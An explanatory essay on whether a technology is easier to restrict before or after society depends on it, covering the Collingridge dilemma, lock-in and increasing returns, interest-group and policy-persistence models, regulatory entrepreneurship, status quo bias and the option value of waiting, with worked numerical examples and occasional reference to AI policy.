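# Regulating a Technology Before or After Society Depends on It

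## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Scholars of law, economics and technology have long studied when to regulate. One common view is that governments can restrict a technology more easily before revenue, users and institutions depend on it than afterwards. Scholars first developed this idea by studying nuclear power, pollution and the car, and policy advisers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, argues that early opportunities to make policy matter, because the internet's initial technical decisions persisted even though risks emerged.

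*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article by the environmental law scholar Edward Parson, illustrates the contrast with two episodes. In the early 1970s, biologists began to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some experts feared that a modified organism could escape and spread catastrophically. Scientists paused the work, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. With cars, regulators started to clean up emissions only after manufacturers had put millions of polluting vehicles on the road.

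The contrast is suggestive but proves little, because the moratorium only had to bind a small, close network of researchers, many of them on public grants, while the car rules had to bind a large industry and its customers. The car rules also did eventually come, and the moratorium ended once the experts felt confident enough to go on.

Society depends on a technology when restricting it would reduce firms' revenue or disrupt users' habits or institutions' operations. An early constraint is a binding limit adopted before substantial dependence exists, whatever the calendar date, and a late constraint is one adopted after. Advocates of early action often treat three questions as one: whether an early constraint is easier to pass, whether it lasts, and whether it is the right rule.

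### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma. The knowledge half of the dilemma is that while a technology is young, nobody can foresee its social effects well enough to justify a limit, because many of the effects appear only with use at scale. The power half is that by the time the effects are plain, firms, users and other technologies have adjusted around it, and control, in Collingridge's words, "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

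Late change can be costly and slow to different degrees, and retellings of the dilemma often state the difficulty more strongly. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), a defence of the European Union's AI Act, describes late change as "exceedingly costly or even impossible". History does not support the claim that it is impossible. Parson points out that industrial democracies have sharply reduced the harm from many technologies already in wide use, though he treats this as evidence against only the most extreme statement of the dilemma.

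Collingridge's remedy gets less attention than the problem he described. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he took error to be unavoidable, so he looked for ways to make errors easy to undo rather than asking governments to forecast better. In Genus and Stirling's account of his terms, a decision is corrigible if people can find and fix specific mistakes in it. It is controllable if its "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, is low and the remedy works in time. When nobody knew the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, so that abandoning them would waste little.

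Electricity supply illustrates what Collingridge meant. Planners forecast rising demand and build a few large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand rises and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. A system of many small units would leave more ways to change course but lose some economies of scale. He found the same problem in system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which all had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

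If Collingridge is right, designers and buyers can limit dependence on a technology even as time passes and sales grow. An early constraint that keeps the technology replaceable might do more for later control than one aimed at a speculative harm. Other writers still hope to solve the knowledge half of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early on. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists early prediction of possible futures as one way out of the dilemma, along with keeping the rules flexible.

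### What the critics dispute

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, doubt three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that innovation runs in sequence from science to market, with an early end and a late end. They reply that research, design and use feed back into one another, and add that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The second is that the relevant knowledge consists only of forecasts of factual consequences. Assessors can also examine the purposes that researchers build into a project from the start. The third is that whoever controls a technology stands outside it, which leaves out the researchers and others who shape it from within.

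Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, argues that many new technologies build on older ones or combine them, so people know, or could know, a good deal about the risks at the outset. Parson reaches a similar view from environmental law: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". He says the hardest cases involve a newly discovered mechanism of harm, whether or not the technology is new. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when chemists showed in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys stratospheric ozone.

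The European Environment Agency, however, drew twelve "late lessons" from case studies of hazards and found that every activity in them had gone through some formal or informal risk assessment. The assessors had neglected the near-certainty that something would lie outside the assessment's scope. So the knowledge half seems to hold well for some technologies and badly for others. That matters for whether an early constraint is wise, but it doesn't affect the power half, which is the basis for the claim about ease.

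Genus and Stirling are friendlier critics who mainly complain that people cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work. They also object to the metaphor of control, which suggests a machine with an operator. They note that Collingridge wanted affected people to have a say but never explained who counts as affected, or how such people would gain influence against established interests. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that seem to call for fast and broad change. An early constraint may pass easily partly because some of the people it affects, the technology's future users, do not exist yet and cannot object.

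The most damaging criticism of a test is that "early" and "late" are vague. Measuring how much society depends on the technology, rather than calendar time, partly solves this problem.

### Three kinds of dependence

**Revenue.** Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, describes how revenue turns into political resistance. The firms behind a new technology may be start-ups with no lobbyists, and even if some have them, the firms may lack a trade association that can stop members from leaving the lobbying to others. Later the firms grow, organise and hire, which gives more of the public a stake in the product. Analysts can measure this kind of dependence by the share of firms' income that comes from the restricted product, the capital firms could not recover, the jobs tied to the product, and spending on lobbying.

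Users can depend on a technology so much that restricting it would fail even if no firm opposed the restriction. Wansley calls this social norm entrenchment and distinguishes it from lobbying. He gives the hypothetical example of mobile phones causing cancer. An industry survey put US subscribers at about 5.3 million in 1990 and 11 million in 1992, which he thinks was few enough for a restriction to have been politically possible. Today the public would resist one even if the telephone companies did not. Subscriber counts are only a crude measure of entrenchment. Better measures are how often people use the product, how much they would have to be paid to give it up, and how good the substitutes are. Wansley remarks, for example, that texting has perhaps made voice calls less necessary.

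Institutions such as hospitals, courts and welfare offices may build their procedures around a technology, and other technologies may come to rely on it. The natural measures of this dependence are the tasks that would stop without the technology, the time and money needed to replace it, the length of the contracts, and whether staff can still do the work the old way. Collingridge's warning signs, such as lead time and specialised infrastructure, also apply to this kind of dependence.

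A technology's number of users, its revenue and how much society depends on it may not rise together. A free service may have millions of users but hardly any revenue, and a specialised industrial control system may have only a few customers, who cannot run without it. Researchers also have to set the threshold for "substantial" dependence before they look at the outcomes. Otherwise they can classify every rule that passed as early, which makes the claim they are testing true by definition.

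### Four measures of "easier", and a separate question

The simplest measure is the chance of adoption, meaning the share of seriously proposed limits that become binding. Wansley expects this chance to fall as an industry entrenches itself. Parson gives reasons to expect it to rise, at least where the mechanism of harm is well understood. He writes that advocates of control often lose the first round or two, "but the longer game is in their favor". As a polluting activity grows, it becomes harder to argue that the activity is too small to matter.

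By Wansley's own account, a US agency that wants to make a rule must answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and survive review in court, and each step requires information that nobody has about a new technology. An early constraint can therefore be politically easy but legally hard.

The adoption of a rule does not show its stringency, meaning how far it forces people to change what they would otherwise do. A legislature may pass an early constraint without a fight because it forbids something that no firm yet wants to do, and passing such a rule is at most a weak success for early action.

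Durability is how long a rule stays in force with its content intact. A rule can end by repeal, but a later exemption or a regulator's decision to stop enforcing it can also make it ineffective while its text stays on the books.

The last measure is the cost of compliance, which is close to what Collingridge called control cost. Complying early can be cheaper because a firm can change a design before it builds the factory. But methods of control improve with time, and Parson observes that research and argument over feasibility can bring costs down to a moderate level. A fair count would include the benefits that users lose, which are hard to see after an early constraint because the users never had the product.

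None of these measures shows whether a rule is wise. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for early intervention because harms in complex systems can cascade before anyone responds. That is a reason to want an early constraint, but not to expect one to pass. By contrast, *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that regulators should hold back while a technology is still taking shape, because the less formed it is, the harder it is to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that legal responses to technology are prone to overreach, and that established companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. If these critics are right, durability has a drawback, because a mistaken rule does more damage the longer it lasts.

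Acting early also raises a problem of legitimacy. Wansley thinks the case for acting early is straightforward when the aim is to prevent a lobby from later blocking a justified rule. The case is less straightforward when the reason is that a future majority will like the product, and he concedes that any argument for limiting what later majorities may decide is "problematic".

### Why a fair test is hard

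Dependence and evidence of harm tend to grow together. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where society learns about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, where knowledge improves over time at a fixed scale. Under learning by doing, the growth that reveals a danger also creates interest groups that will defend the technology.

A little notation shows what this does to a comparison. Let $A$ be the chance that a proposed limit passes, $D$ the level of dependence and $H$ the harm that people can see. Then, if nothing else changes, over time

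$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial D}\,\frac{dD}{dt} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial H}\,\frac{dH}{dt}.$$

The claim is that $\partial A/\partial D$ is negative, meaning that more dependence lowers the chance of adoption when visible harm is held fixed. But visible harm presumably raises that chance, so when $D$ and $H$ both rise, their effects work in opposite directions. A raw comparison of early and late proposals shows only the combined effect. Legislatures could pass late constraints as often as early ones even if dependence made adoption much less likely, because greater visible harm had offset its effect. The informative cases are those where only one of the two changed, as when laboratory work exposes a danger before a product spreads.

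Missing records are another obstacle. A technology stopped early has no sales figures or accident statistics, and historians rarely write about it. Early proposals that died in committee also leave little trace. The early constraints that people remember, such as the moratorium on DNA splicing, are an unrepresentative sample, and even the lesson of that moratorium is open to dispute. No catastrophe followed when the research resumed, but Parson allows that this may be because the risk was managed well or because scientists took a perilous step and were lucky.

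Selection also distorts the late cases. Lawmakers mostly attempt late constraints when the harm is large, because few would take on an established industry otherwise. Their success rate is therefore weak evidence of how late constraints would fare in ordinary cases, where nobody proposes them. Early constraints may be concentrated where the targets are few or weak.

Usefulness is a confounder, since people come to depend on technologies partly because they are useful. When voters or legislators refuse to restrict a popular technology, we can't tell from the vote alone whether they are trapped by past choices or have judged correctly that the benefits exceed the harm.

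Wansley admits that he cannot prove his claims in the abstract and can only offer examples: fracking, electronic cigarettes and, more tentatively, self-driving cars. Other kinds of evidence avoid some of these obstacles, but each has drawbacks.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic theory | How dependence could block a rule, or help one | Which mechanism is stronger in practice |
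| Models of decision under uncertainty | When acting early is worth more than waiting | Whether a legislature would pass the rule |
| Psychological experiments | Whether people favour an arrangement merely because it exists (status quo bias) | Whether that preference decides real legislation |
| Close votes | Whether passing a rule makes it last, by comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats | Whether passing it before dependence made the difference |
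| New and existing products under one law | Whether regulators treat established products more gently | Whether dependence explains it, since regulators also know more about old products |
| Case histories | The order of events and who opposed what | How typical the case is |
| Corporate promises, such as the windfall clause (a pledge to give away part of any extreme profits) | Whether firms will bind themselves before the money arrives | Whether they will comply once it has |
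| AI laws up to 2026 | How rules fare while dependence is growing fast | How long the rules will last |

The strongest evidence for the claim would be cases where visible harm was similar but dependence differed, and the more dependent society passed weaker limits or none. The claim would be weakened if dependence made no difference in such cases, or if early limits passed easily but proved ineffective or short-lived.

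## Theories of why dependence makes restriction harder, and one that says the opposite

Dependence can make a technology harder to restrict even if its visible harm stays the same and no one lobbies for it. The simplest reason is that users may have made the technology more valuable to one another, so each of them loses by leaving it.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more valuable to the next. These returns can come from experience, as engineers learn from machines in service and improve the design, or from compatibility. The economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it.

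The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how such technologies compete. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), a working paper that led to his well-known 1989 article, opens with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first, drivers choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, though it may not be the better side.

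In the model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each technology has a base value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. Suppose that an old technology is worth $10 + 0.1\,n_O$ to a newcomer, where $n_O$ is the number of people who already use it, and that a rival is worth $12 + 0.1\,n_R$. With equal numbers of users, the rival is better by 2. A newcomer will still choose the old technology if

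$$10 + 0.1\,n_O > 12 + 0.1\,n_R, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n_O - n_R > 20.$$

Once the old technology leads by more than 20 users, every newcomer chooses it and the rival never recovers. Arthur's full model has two kinds of buyer with opposite tastes who arrive in random order. The lead rises and falls at random until it crosses a threshold, after which both kinds of buyer choose the same technology. An observer who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

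After lock-in, the tax needed to turn newcomers to the rival grows with the old technology's lead. In the example, a tax of $t$ on each new adoption of the old technology moves the threshold from 20 users to $20 + 10t$. If the old technology leads by $L$ users, the tax therefore has to exceed $0.1L - 2$, which is 1 for a lead of 30 and 98 for a lead of 1,000. This is a simple case of Collingridge's point that the cost of controlling a technology rises with its use. Arthur concludes that under increasing returns "timing becomes all-important", because a push at the outset can decide the result, whereas small taxes and subsidies have no effect after lock-in.

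He does not think every technology behaves this way. Hydroelectric power costs more as engineers use up the good dam sites, and he expects most methods of generating electricity to share the market for similar reasons. For such technologies, he says, timing matters little. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from experience run out.

Arthur was writing about taxes and subsidies, and an outright ban works differently. Suppose 100 people use the old technology, nobody uses the rival, and users benefit from later joiners as well as earlier ones, as they do on a network. Each user gets a benefit of 20, and anyone who left alone would get about 12. If all 100 moved together, each would get 22. A government that ordered everyone to move at once could leave them better off, apart from the cost of moving. This is politically difficult because users compare what they have with the rival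 as it is today, and they have to trust that everyone else will move too.

If the technology has no rival, a ban takes away its whole value, and each user's loss grows with the network. In the example, each user loses 11 when there are 10 users and 110 when there are 1,000. So a late ban has more opponents, and each of them has more to lose.

### The dispute over lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices can last, but doubt that markets often stay with a technology when a better one is available. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) criticizes other writers for merging three cases that have little in common. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, it turns out badly because of facts that nobody knew at the time, which they consider regrettable but not inefficient. In the third, people failed to make an improvement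 that was feasible, worth its cost and known to someone. They call only this third case a remediable error.

They expect such errors to be rare because anyone who knows of a better path can profit by moving people onto it. They illustrate this with a table of Arthur's in which technology A pays the first adopter 10 and technology B pays only 4, although B becomes the better technology as more people adopt it. They treat A and B as two towns where firms benefit from being near each other. A landowner who expected 100 firms to come could spend up to 2,090 on attracting them to town B, but only 1,450 on attracting them to town A. The owner of the better site can therefore outbid the other owner, and a patent can give the owner of a technology the same incentive to attract adopters.

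Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony launched its Betamax in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began to sell machines in the rival VHS format, whose larger cassette allowed longer recordings. Buyers preferred VHS despite Beta's head start. It outsold Beta within months, and by more than two to one in the United States by mid-1979.

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous example on the other side. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY layout was inferior and that typists were stuck with it because everyone had trained on it. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), found virtually no evidence that it is inferior to Dvorak, its best-known rival. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that QWERTY was deliberately arranged to reduce jamming. Early typewriters jammed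 when neighbouring metal typebars swung up one after the other, so the layout placed letters side by side in the mechanism only if they rarely occur together in English. In a 145,000-word text by Mark Twain, letters with neighbouring typebars followed each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

That count undermines the story that QWERTY won by chance. It weakens Arthur's theory less, because he thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for good reasons and keep it after conditions have changed. QWERTY seems to fit that description whether or not a better layout exists, since it was designed around typebars and is still standard on keyboards that have none.

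Laboratory results are mixed as well. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had subjects choose between competing platforms, one of which was worse but had a head start. The subjects never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland reproduced this result in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), but it no longer held when they raised some of the payoffs that subjects received for failing to coordinate. This change should not have mattered by the usual theoretical criteria.

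The evidence that markets get stuck with worse products is therefore thin. But Liebowitz and Margolis's argument depends on somebody being able to profit from a switch, which limits how far it applies to regulation. Governments often restrict a technology because it harms people who neither make it nor buy it, and nobody earns a profit by sparing them. Switching also still has costs. Liebowitz and Margolis would count these in full, since they think a critic of the market has to name a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs. Some late constraints should fail by that standard.

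### Concentrated interests

Lobbying is a second mechanism. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, members benefit from a campaign whether or not they help with it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others.

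Wansley's account of how emerging industries entrench themselves relies on the gap between what a restriction costs each firm and what it saves each member of the public. Suppose a restriction would cost five firms \$20 million each and spare ten million people a harm worth \$20 each. The public would gain \$200 million and the firms would lose \$100 million, but each firm would pay for lobbyists and hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to protect \$20. The same restriction faces much weaker opposition before the firms have revenue.

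Concentrated interests can also favour early restriction. A new technology often threatens an established industry, such as taxis or hotels, that has had lobbyists for decades. A proposal to restrict the technology may then have organised support and no organised opposition. It would pass easily, but that would not be good evidence that it was wise.

In *Policy Persistence* (1995, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999), the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris call the usual story about interest groups "seriously incomplete". If farmers can organise to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised to get it in the first place, so it would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. The same objection applies to technology, because investors who expect large profits could lobby for permissive laws before the first sale. A theory of timing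 therefore has to explain what the technology's growth itself changes.

### Why firms defend the rules they have invested under

In Coate and Morris's explanation, firms respond to a policy by spending money they cannot get back. Their model has one firm, two periods and two lines of business. A government policy, such as a subsidy or a favourable regulation, makes line B more profitable than line A, and the firm pays a cost $s$ each time it moves between them. Before the second period, the firm can offer a politician money to have the policy in force. The politician cares about both this money and the country's total wealth.

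Say that line A earns 10 per period, that line B earns 14 with the policy and 5 without it, and that moving costs 3. If the firm is in A, the policy would let it earn $14 - 3 = 11$ instead of 10, so it will pay at most 1. If it is already in B, it earns 14 with the policy, while without it the firm has to move back and ends up with $10 - 3 = 7$. It will then pay up to 7. In general, writing $\pi_A$ for the profit in A and $\pi_B$ for the profit in B under the policy,

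$$\underbrace{(\pi_B + s - \pi_A)}_{\text{firm already in B}} - \underbrace{(\pi_B - s - \pi_A)}_{\text{firm still in A}} = 2s.$$

The gap is twice the moving cost because a firm in B has already paid to get in and would have to pay again to get out.

Investment also lowers the payment a politician requires to adopt the policy. Suppose the policy costs the public 10. If the firm is in A, adopting the policy cuts total wealth from 10 to $14 - 3 - 10 = 1$, a loss of 9. If the firm is in B, total wealth is 7 without the policy and $14 - 10 = 4$ with it, a loss of 3. A politician who values a unit of private payment as much as a unit of national wealth will therefore want at least 9 in the first case and at least 3 in the second. The firm in A can offer at most 1 and fails, while the firm in B can offer up to 7 and succeeds. With these numbers, the policy is in force in the second period only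 if it was in force in the first. If moving cost nothing, the second period's policy would not depend on the first's.

The mechanism works for both permissive and restrictive policies. When the law permits a technology, firms build plants to make it and will then pay to keep the permission. When the law restricts it, other firms invest in substitutes or compliance equipment, which gives them a reason to defend the restriction. Firms that might have made the restricted product have invested elsewhere, so they will pay less to legalise it. Coate and Morris mention a similar case, in which an "anti new technology" policy is in effect already in place before an invention and becomes a matter for decision only afterwards.

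An early constraint has a chance of lasting if people invest because of it, since they then have a reason to defend it to protect what they have already spent. A ban that leads nobody to build anything has no such defenders, so whether it survives depends on how much its opponents have at stake.

Even a temporary measure can have permanent effects in the model. Coate and Morris consider a development bank that lends on condition that a government drop a protectionist policy for one period. Firms leave the protected sector during that period and no longer find it worthwhile to lobby for the policy's return. A moratorium on a technology might work the same way if developers used the pause to invest in something else. A politician who wants a policy for only one period may also reject it, foreseeing that nobody will be able to remove it once firms have adjusted.

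Coate and Morris get these results by assuming that citizens do not organise, since organised citizens would bid against the firm. If many firms benefit, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the policy can lapse. The results also require a politician who cares about both money and national wealth, because one who cared only about national wealth would never keep the policy, and one who cared only about money would always grant it in return for payment, whatever had happened earlier. Researchers can test the model's prediction that policies last longer when firms have sunk more money in response to them.

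### Firms that grow in order to change the law

In Coate and Morris's model, firms invest because a policy makes it profitable. Some companies instead invest to get a policy they do not yet have. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines its title phrase as entering a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. The paper contrasts this with ordinary lobbying, which mostly protects existing lawful businesses. For example, US carmakers fought fuel-efficiency rules, but those companies were not founded on a plan to legalize car production.

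A regulatory entrepreneur starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If they do respond, the company asks its users to pressure officials, as Uber did in New York in 2015. These companies make the dispute as public as they can, whereas lobbyists have traditionally worked quietly through their access to officials.

Appealing to users gets around the obstacle that Olson described. A company's customers are a large group with small stakes, and most of them would do nothing on their own. But a company with an app on every customer's phone can tell them what they stand to lose and ask them to sign a petition, at very little cost. This may be how the user dependence that Wansley describes turns into political pressure.

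The strategy suits some technologies much better than others. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), Pollman said that it favours start-ups with plenty of money, good connections, mass appeal and a business that can grow quickly. A maker of industrial control systems has no large body of users to call on for support. Pollman also said that trying to change the law is often highly uncertain, and some attempts have failed. The music-sharing service Napster went bankrupt after a court ordered it to comply with the law. ResponsibleOhio spent more than \$20 million on a losing ballot initiative that would have legalised marijuana and given the group's own backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use.

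A rule made before people depend on a technology gives little protection if officials do not enforce it while dependence is still low. Many cities had strict taxi rules long before anyone depended on ride-hailing. Ride-hailing companies broke or sidestepped those rules, built up a following, and in many places got them changed.

Deliberate growth also makes the claim harder to test. Companies have the most reason to race for users where they expect a restriction, so the threat of regulation can itself cause dependence. If restrictions fail more often where companies grew fast, this may be partly because companies chose to grow fast where they already saw a chance of defeating a restriction.

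### How uncertainty can block an early rule

All these mechanisms make restriction harder as time passes, but *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) identifies one that can make an early rule harder to pass than a late one. It shows that voters can reject a reform that most of them would support once in force, if they know how many people will gain but not who.

Imagine 100 voters and a proposed limit on a new technology. Forty of them are sure that the limit would benefit them by 0.2 each. The other 60 do not know their fate. They know only that 20 of them will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2. Each of the 60 therefore expects

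$$\frac{20 \times 0.2 - 40 \times 0.2}{60} = -\frac{4}{60} \approx -0.07.$$

All 60 vote against the limit, so it fails 60 to 40. Had it passed, 60 people would have been better off and would have voted to keep it. This can happen even if no one is irrational or afraid of risk, and even if every voter knows that a majority would end up in favour.

Uncertainty can also have the reverse effect. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 people in 100 are sure to gain 0.3. The other 90 don't know which 20 of them will gain 0.3 and which 70 will lose 0.067. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes for the reform, and then 70 people discover that they have lost. An early constraint could pass this way and be repealed once people learn who loses from it.

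Voters learn who gains and who loses from a reform only if it passes, so they can reverse a bad reform but keep rejecting a good one. Fernandez and Rodrik call this a status quo bias, although nobody in their model prefers the present for its own sake. They use it to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed trade liberalisation before authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its firmest defenders.

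A new technology differs from their model because it keeps spreading after legislators reject a limit, and people learn from its spread whether it harms them. Legislators can therefore pass a limit later that they rejected earlier. This gives a theoretical basis for Parson's view that advocates of control lose early but win later. This argument assumes that the law allows a technology until someone forbids it. Where a product needs approval before sale, the approval is the reform, and the same bias protects the restriction.

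However, the economist Antonio Ciccone pointed out in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004) that once a reform is in place, people move into the activities that benefit from it. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start had they known its full effects. Similarly, if people take jobs in a new industry while legislators wait for evidence, they gain a reason to vote against restricting the technology.

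### When ignorance helps agreement

An older argument holds that people agree on a rule more easily when they do not know how it will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make this argument in *The Calculus of Consent* about the choice of a constitution, which they define as "a set of rules that is agreed upon in advance". People who choose such rules cannot tell which position they will occupy when the rules apply, so self-interest leads them to give weight to every position. Later writers call this the veil of uncertainty, and some apply it to AI profits that no company yet knows it will earn.

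Both results can be right, because they make different assumptions about what voters know. If the same limit will produce 60 winners and 40 losers, but none of the 100 voters knows which they will be, each expects a gain of $(60 \times 0.2 - 40 \times 0.2)/100 = 0.04$, and all of them vote for it. The limit failed in the earlier example because 40 of the winners already knew who they were, so the other 60 voters were more likely to lose than to gain.

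More generally, let $G$ be the total net gain from a rule, $g$ the gains of people who already know they will win, and $m$ the number of people who are still uncertain. Each uncertain person's expected gain is $(G - g)/m$, which is negative whenever the known winners' gains exceed the total net gain. The table keeps the same 60 winners and 40 losers and changes only how many winners know in advance, while none of the losers know.

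| Winners who know in advance | Expected gain of each other voter | Votes for the limit | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 100 | Passes |
| 10 | 0.02 | 100 | Passes |
| 30 | −0.03 | 30 | Fails |
| 40 | −0.07 | 40 | Fails |
| 55 | −0.16 | 55 | Passes |
| 60 | −0.20 | 60 | Passes |

With these numbers, the limit passes when almost nobody knows their position, fails when between 20 and 50 of the winners know theirs, and passes again when the known winners form a majority. The chance of adopting a limit can therefore fall and then rise as a technology matures.

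The veil argument requires a rule so general and long-lasting that almost nobody can predict how it will affect them. Fernandez and Rodrik's result requires that most people cannot predict this, but that those with the most to gain can. It also requires a political system that counts votes without weighing how strongly people feel, and compensation that is unreliable. In the example, the 40 sure winners gain 8 in total, enough to pay the other 60 for their votes. But once the limit is in force, 60 people benefit from it, and that majority may refuse to pay.

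Fernandez and Rodrik also note that a large reform frightens cautious voters more than a small one does. This caution works against limiting a technology if voters see the limit as the greater risk, but in favour of it if they think leaving the technology unrestricted is riskier.

For a new technology, the people most likely to know whether they would gain or lose from a limit are its founders and investors, who can see that it would cost them money. In a simple vote, this makes the limit more likely to pass. If 30 of the 40 losers know they would lose and nobody else knows how the limit would affect them, each of the other 70 voters expects a gain of about 0.14, and the limit passes by 70 votes to 30. But founders and investors do not rely only on their votes. They are a small group with large stakes, the kind that organises most easily in Olson's theory, and they can organise before the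 technology's future victims know who they are.

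## Economic models of when to regulate under uncertainty

Most economic models of when to regulate leave out lobbies and voters. They assume a regulator that wants what is best for society, knows how likely each outcome is, and can always carry out its decisions. In these models, the best time to act often depends on how hard it would be to restrict the technology later.

### The option value of waiting

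The option value of waiting is the value of delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. The basic idea comes from work on the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who treat the average outcome as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. If they wait, they can act on what they learn in the meantime, which they can't do once they have cut down the forest.

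Suppose a new technology yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it also causes damage of 60 per period, and after the first period everyone learns whether it does. If removing it is free, deploying it immediately has an expected value of $10 - 0.1 \times 60 = 4$ in the first period and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in the second, because the regulator removes it if it is harmful. The total is 13. Waiting yields nothing in the first period and an expected 9 in the second, so the regulator should deploy immediately.

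If removal is impossible, a harmful technology goes on causing a net loss of 50 in the second period. That period is then worth only $9 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which brings the value of deploying down to 8. Waiting is still worth 9 and is now the better choice. In between, if removal costs $c$, deploying and waiting are equally good when

$$13 - 0.1c = 9, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c = 40.$$

If the removal cost is above 40, the regulator should wait. Above 50, the regulator would leave even a harmful technology in place, because removing it would cost more than the loss it prevents. Dependence enters the model through this removal cost. The model does not estimate the cost for any real technology, which would require records of products that regulators have tried to withdraw.

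An analyst who ignored the fact that the answer was coming would value waiting at only 4, since the regulator would have to deploy in the second period without knowing it. The analyst would compare 8 with 4 and deploy, having left out the option value of 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this value as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. Subtracting 5 from the value of deployment leaves 3, which is less than 4, so the analyst correctly waits. They also stress that waiting isn't always best, even when the option value is positive. If the technology yielded 12 per period instead of 10, deploying it permanently would be worth 12 and waiting 10.8.

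### Rules can be hard to undo too

Regulation also requires spending that can't be recovered. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a coal-burning power company that has to install scrubbers. If the pollution turns out to do little harm, the company has still paid for them.

Suppose a technology already in use has the same 10% chance of causing damage of 60 per period, and a filter that stops the damage costs 11. The regulator should wait one period before deciding whether to require the filter, because the expected cost of waiting is only 7.1, made up of 6 in damage and 1.1 for the 10% chance of having to buy the filter later. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours fitting the filter now, because it compares the filter's cost with the expected damage of 12 over two periods. If the first period's pollution never clears and is enough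 to do the full damage in both periods, the expected cost of waiting rises to 12, and the regulator should require the filter at once.

In Pindyck's fuller model, the damage from each unit of pollution rises and falls at random, and the regulator can pay once to end emissions for good. It should act when the damage reaches a threshold, which is higher than the ordinary cost-benefit threshold by a factor of $\gamma/(\gamma - 1)$. If damage has no upward or downward trend,

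$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}},$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $\sigma$ measures how much the damage fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4% a year and fluctuations of 20%, $\gamma$ is 2, so damage must reach twice the ordinary threshold before the regulator acts. Long-lasting pollution pulls the other way. With the same discount rate, the threshold for a pollutant that never decays is half that for one that decays by 4% a year.

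In Coate and Morris's theory, a rule lasts because firms have sunk money into complying with it, and society loses that money if the rule was a mistake. Irreversibility is therefore not a general argument for early constraints.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

So far, the harm in the example has become known over time, whether or not anyone deployed the technology. If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, a regulator that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, and waiting is worth only 4. Deploying is then the better choice even if removal is impossible.

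| How people learn of the harm | Removal free: deploy / wait | Removal impossible: deploy / wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| With time alone | 13 / 9 | 8 / 9 |
| Only through use | 13 / 4 | 8 / 4 |

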